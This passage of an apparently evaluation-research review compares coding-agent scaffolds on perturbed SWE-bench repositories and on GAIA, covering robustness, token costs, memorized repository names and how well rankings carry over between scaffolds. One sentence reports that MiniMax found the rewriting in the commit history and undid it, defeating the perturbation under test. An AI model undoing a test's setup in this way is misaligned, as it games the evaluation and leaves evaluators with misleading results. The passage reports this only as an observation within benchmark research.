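mini-SWE agent's advantage on Verified also depends on one model. Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode. Without Qwen, the average loss works out to about 1.7 points for mini-SWE agent and 0.7 for OpenCode, which reverses the order. The advantage is stronger on Pro, where the models other than Opus lost an average of only 0.3 points with mini-SWE agent, while every model lost roughly 2 points or more with OpenCode.

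Switching scaffolds also changed which model looked most robust. On Verified, Qwen went from the smallest loss to the largest, while MiniMax's loss fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload. The change for Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but noise would also reorder four losses this small. The ranking by success rate was much more stable. Rewriting the repositories left it unchanged in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth only two nearly tied models changed places.

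Even if the scaffolds' results reliably differed, the cause would be unclear because the scaffolds differ in their tools, how they manage context and whether they can use subagents. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by running OpenCode with its subagents switched off and then with only the command line.

### Higher costs, even for successful fixes

Rewriting the repositories raised costs more consistently than it lowered success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful runs rose by 4.0% to 22.9% for all eight pairings of scaffold and model, and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and barely changed with mini-SWE agent.

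Most of the increase on Verified came from more expensive steps. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. Opus with mini-SWE agent took 19.8% fewer steps, but it wrote more than twice as much in each one, and its total cost rose by 4.0%.

Several transformations make files longer, so an agent uses more tokens to read the same function even if it isn't confused. Comparing variants that contain added code with variants that only swap branches or operands would show how much of the increase in token use comes from length.

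These percentages are also small compared with the differences between scaffolds on ordinary tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely to see how the rewriting interfered. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report, and decoy strings misled it. In another, Kimi attributed a failing test to a split string and submitted a wrong fix. MiniMax found the rewriting in the commit history and undid it, which removed the perturbation being tested. Most of these runs were picked because something unusual had happened, so they show possible mechanisms but not how common they are.

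### When familiar names disappear

The 14 transformations rename some local variables but leave the names of files, classes and functions alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed those names as well. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who compared debate with repeated sampling.) They used mini-SWE agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with these losses in points:

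| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded bug report | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Reordering and rewriting did about as much damage as in Mahmud and colleagues' study, but new names did much more. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, the agent reached the same fix but needed 217 actions with the new names, compared with 37 with the original ones.

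Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the models having memorized, during training, where things are in these public repositories. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, though it used 22% more input tokens on the changed versions. This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks.

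The new names may also be less informative. In one example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, which would puzzle a newcomer who had never seen Django. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, used a language model to choose new names that still fitted the code, and changed about 900 names per task. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, showed no general loss on 25 Java tasks, although they tended to explore the code more. Drăgoi warns that the variation between runs was often larger than the effect under study, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

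### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Scaffold effects also depend on the model when inputs are unperturbed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The study used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

The first scaffold is ReAct, the single-agent loop of reasoning and tool use. In the second, a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, a planner writes one complete plan without using tools, and an executor then follows it. The first three columns of numbers show accuracy at Level 2, and the last two show the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold at each level.

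| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Gap, Level 1 | Gap, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 13.4 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 2.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 5.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. Among the Claude models, the prediction held at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

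The table leaves out attempts that a software fault in Anthropic's service cut short. Counting them as wrong halves Opus's gap, to 14.0 points. ReAct's lower scores may also partly reflect its tools. Unlike the other two scaffolds, it had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so differences in tools can't explain the gaps between them. At Level 2, Haiku did 26 points better with the rater, while Gemini did 11 points better with the single plan. Both differences are statistically significant, so neither scaffold was better for both models.

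Starace also predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs. The test compared the single-plan scaffold's advantage over ReAct on those questions with its advantage on the rest. Across five models and two levels, one of the ten comparisons supported the prediction and four contradicted it. That one supporting result disappeared when the interrupted attempts were excluded.

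There were only 16 such questions, too few to show that planning harms file reading, and both Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all their Level 2 file questions correctly with ReAct. But the planner couldn't open the files, so it had to plan work on a spreadsheet without knowing its contents. This may be one reason the expected advantage never appeared.

### Do rankings carry over to another scaffold?

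*ANCHOR* (2026) compares coding agents under two scaffolds, OpenCode and Cline. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% with OpenCode and 30.8% with Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher with Cline. The best model also changed with the scaffold. The comparison has no significance test, but the ten-run averages in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also show that the gap between two models can depend on the scaffold. The coding models DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 scored almost the same with one scaffold (34.4% and 34.9%), but with a simpler one, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%.

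Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well model rankings carry over from one scaffold to another on nine agent benchmarks. Their inter-scaffold reliability is close to 1 if two scaffolds rank the same models alike on the same tasks, and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. It ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. The estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for the 0.15 estimate is 0.004 to 0.577.

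More tasks can't solve this problem. Let *M* be the variance in the models' general ability, and *A* the variance in the advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds. With *s* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*M*/(*M* + *A*/*s*).

If *M* and *A* are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.50, two give 0.67 and four give 0.80, regardless of the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding infinitely many similar tasks to the web-browsing benchmark would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

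To find out whether simple scaffolds are more robust than complex ones, researchers would need to test several of each kind on the same rewritten repositories. Mahmud and colleagues' 17,280 runs include only one of each. More runs of those two would measure their behavior more precisely, but would not show whether other simple scaffolds behave like mini-SWE agent. The same reasoning favors running new variants over repeating old ones.
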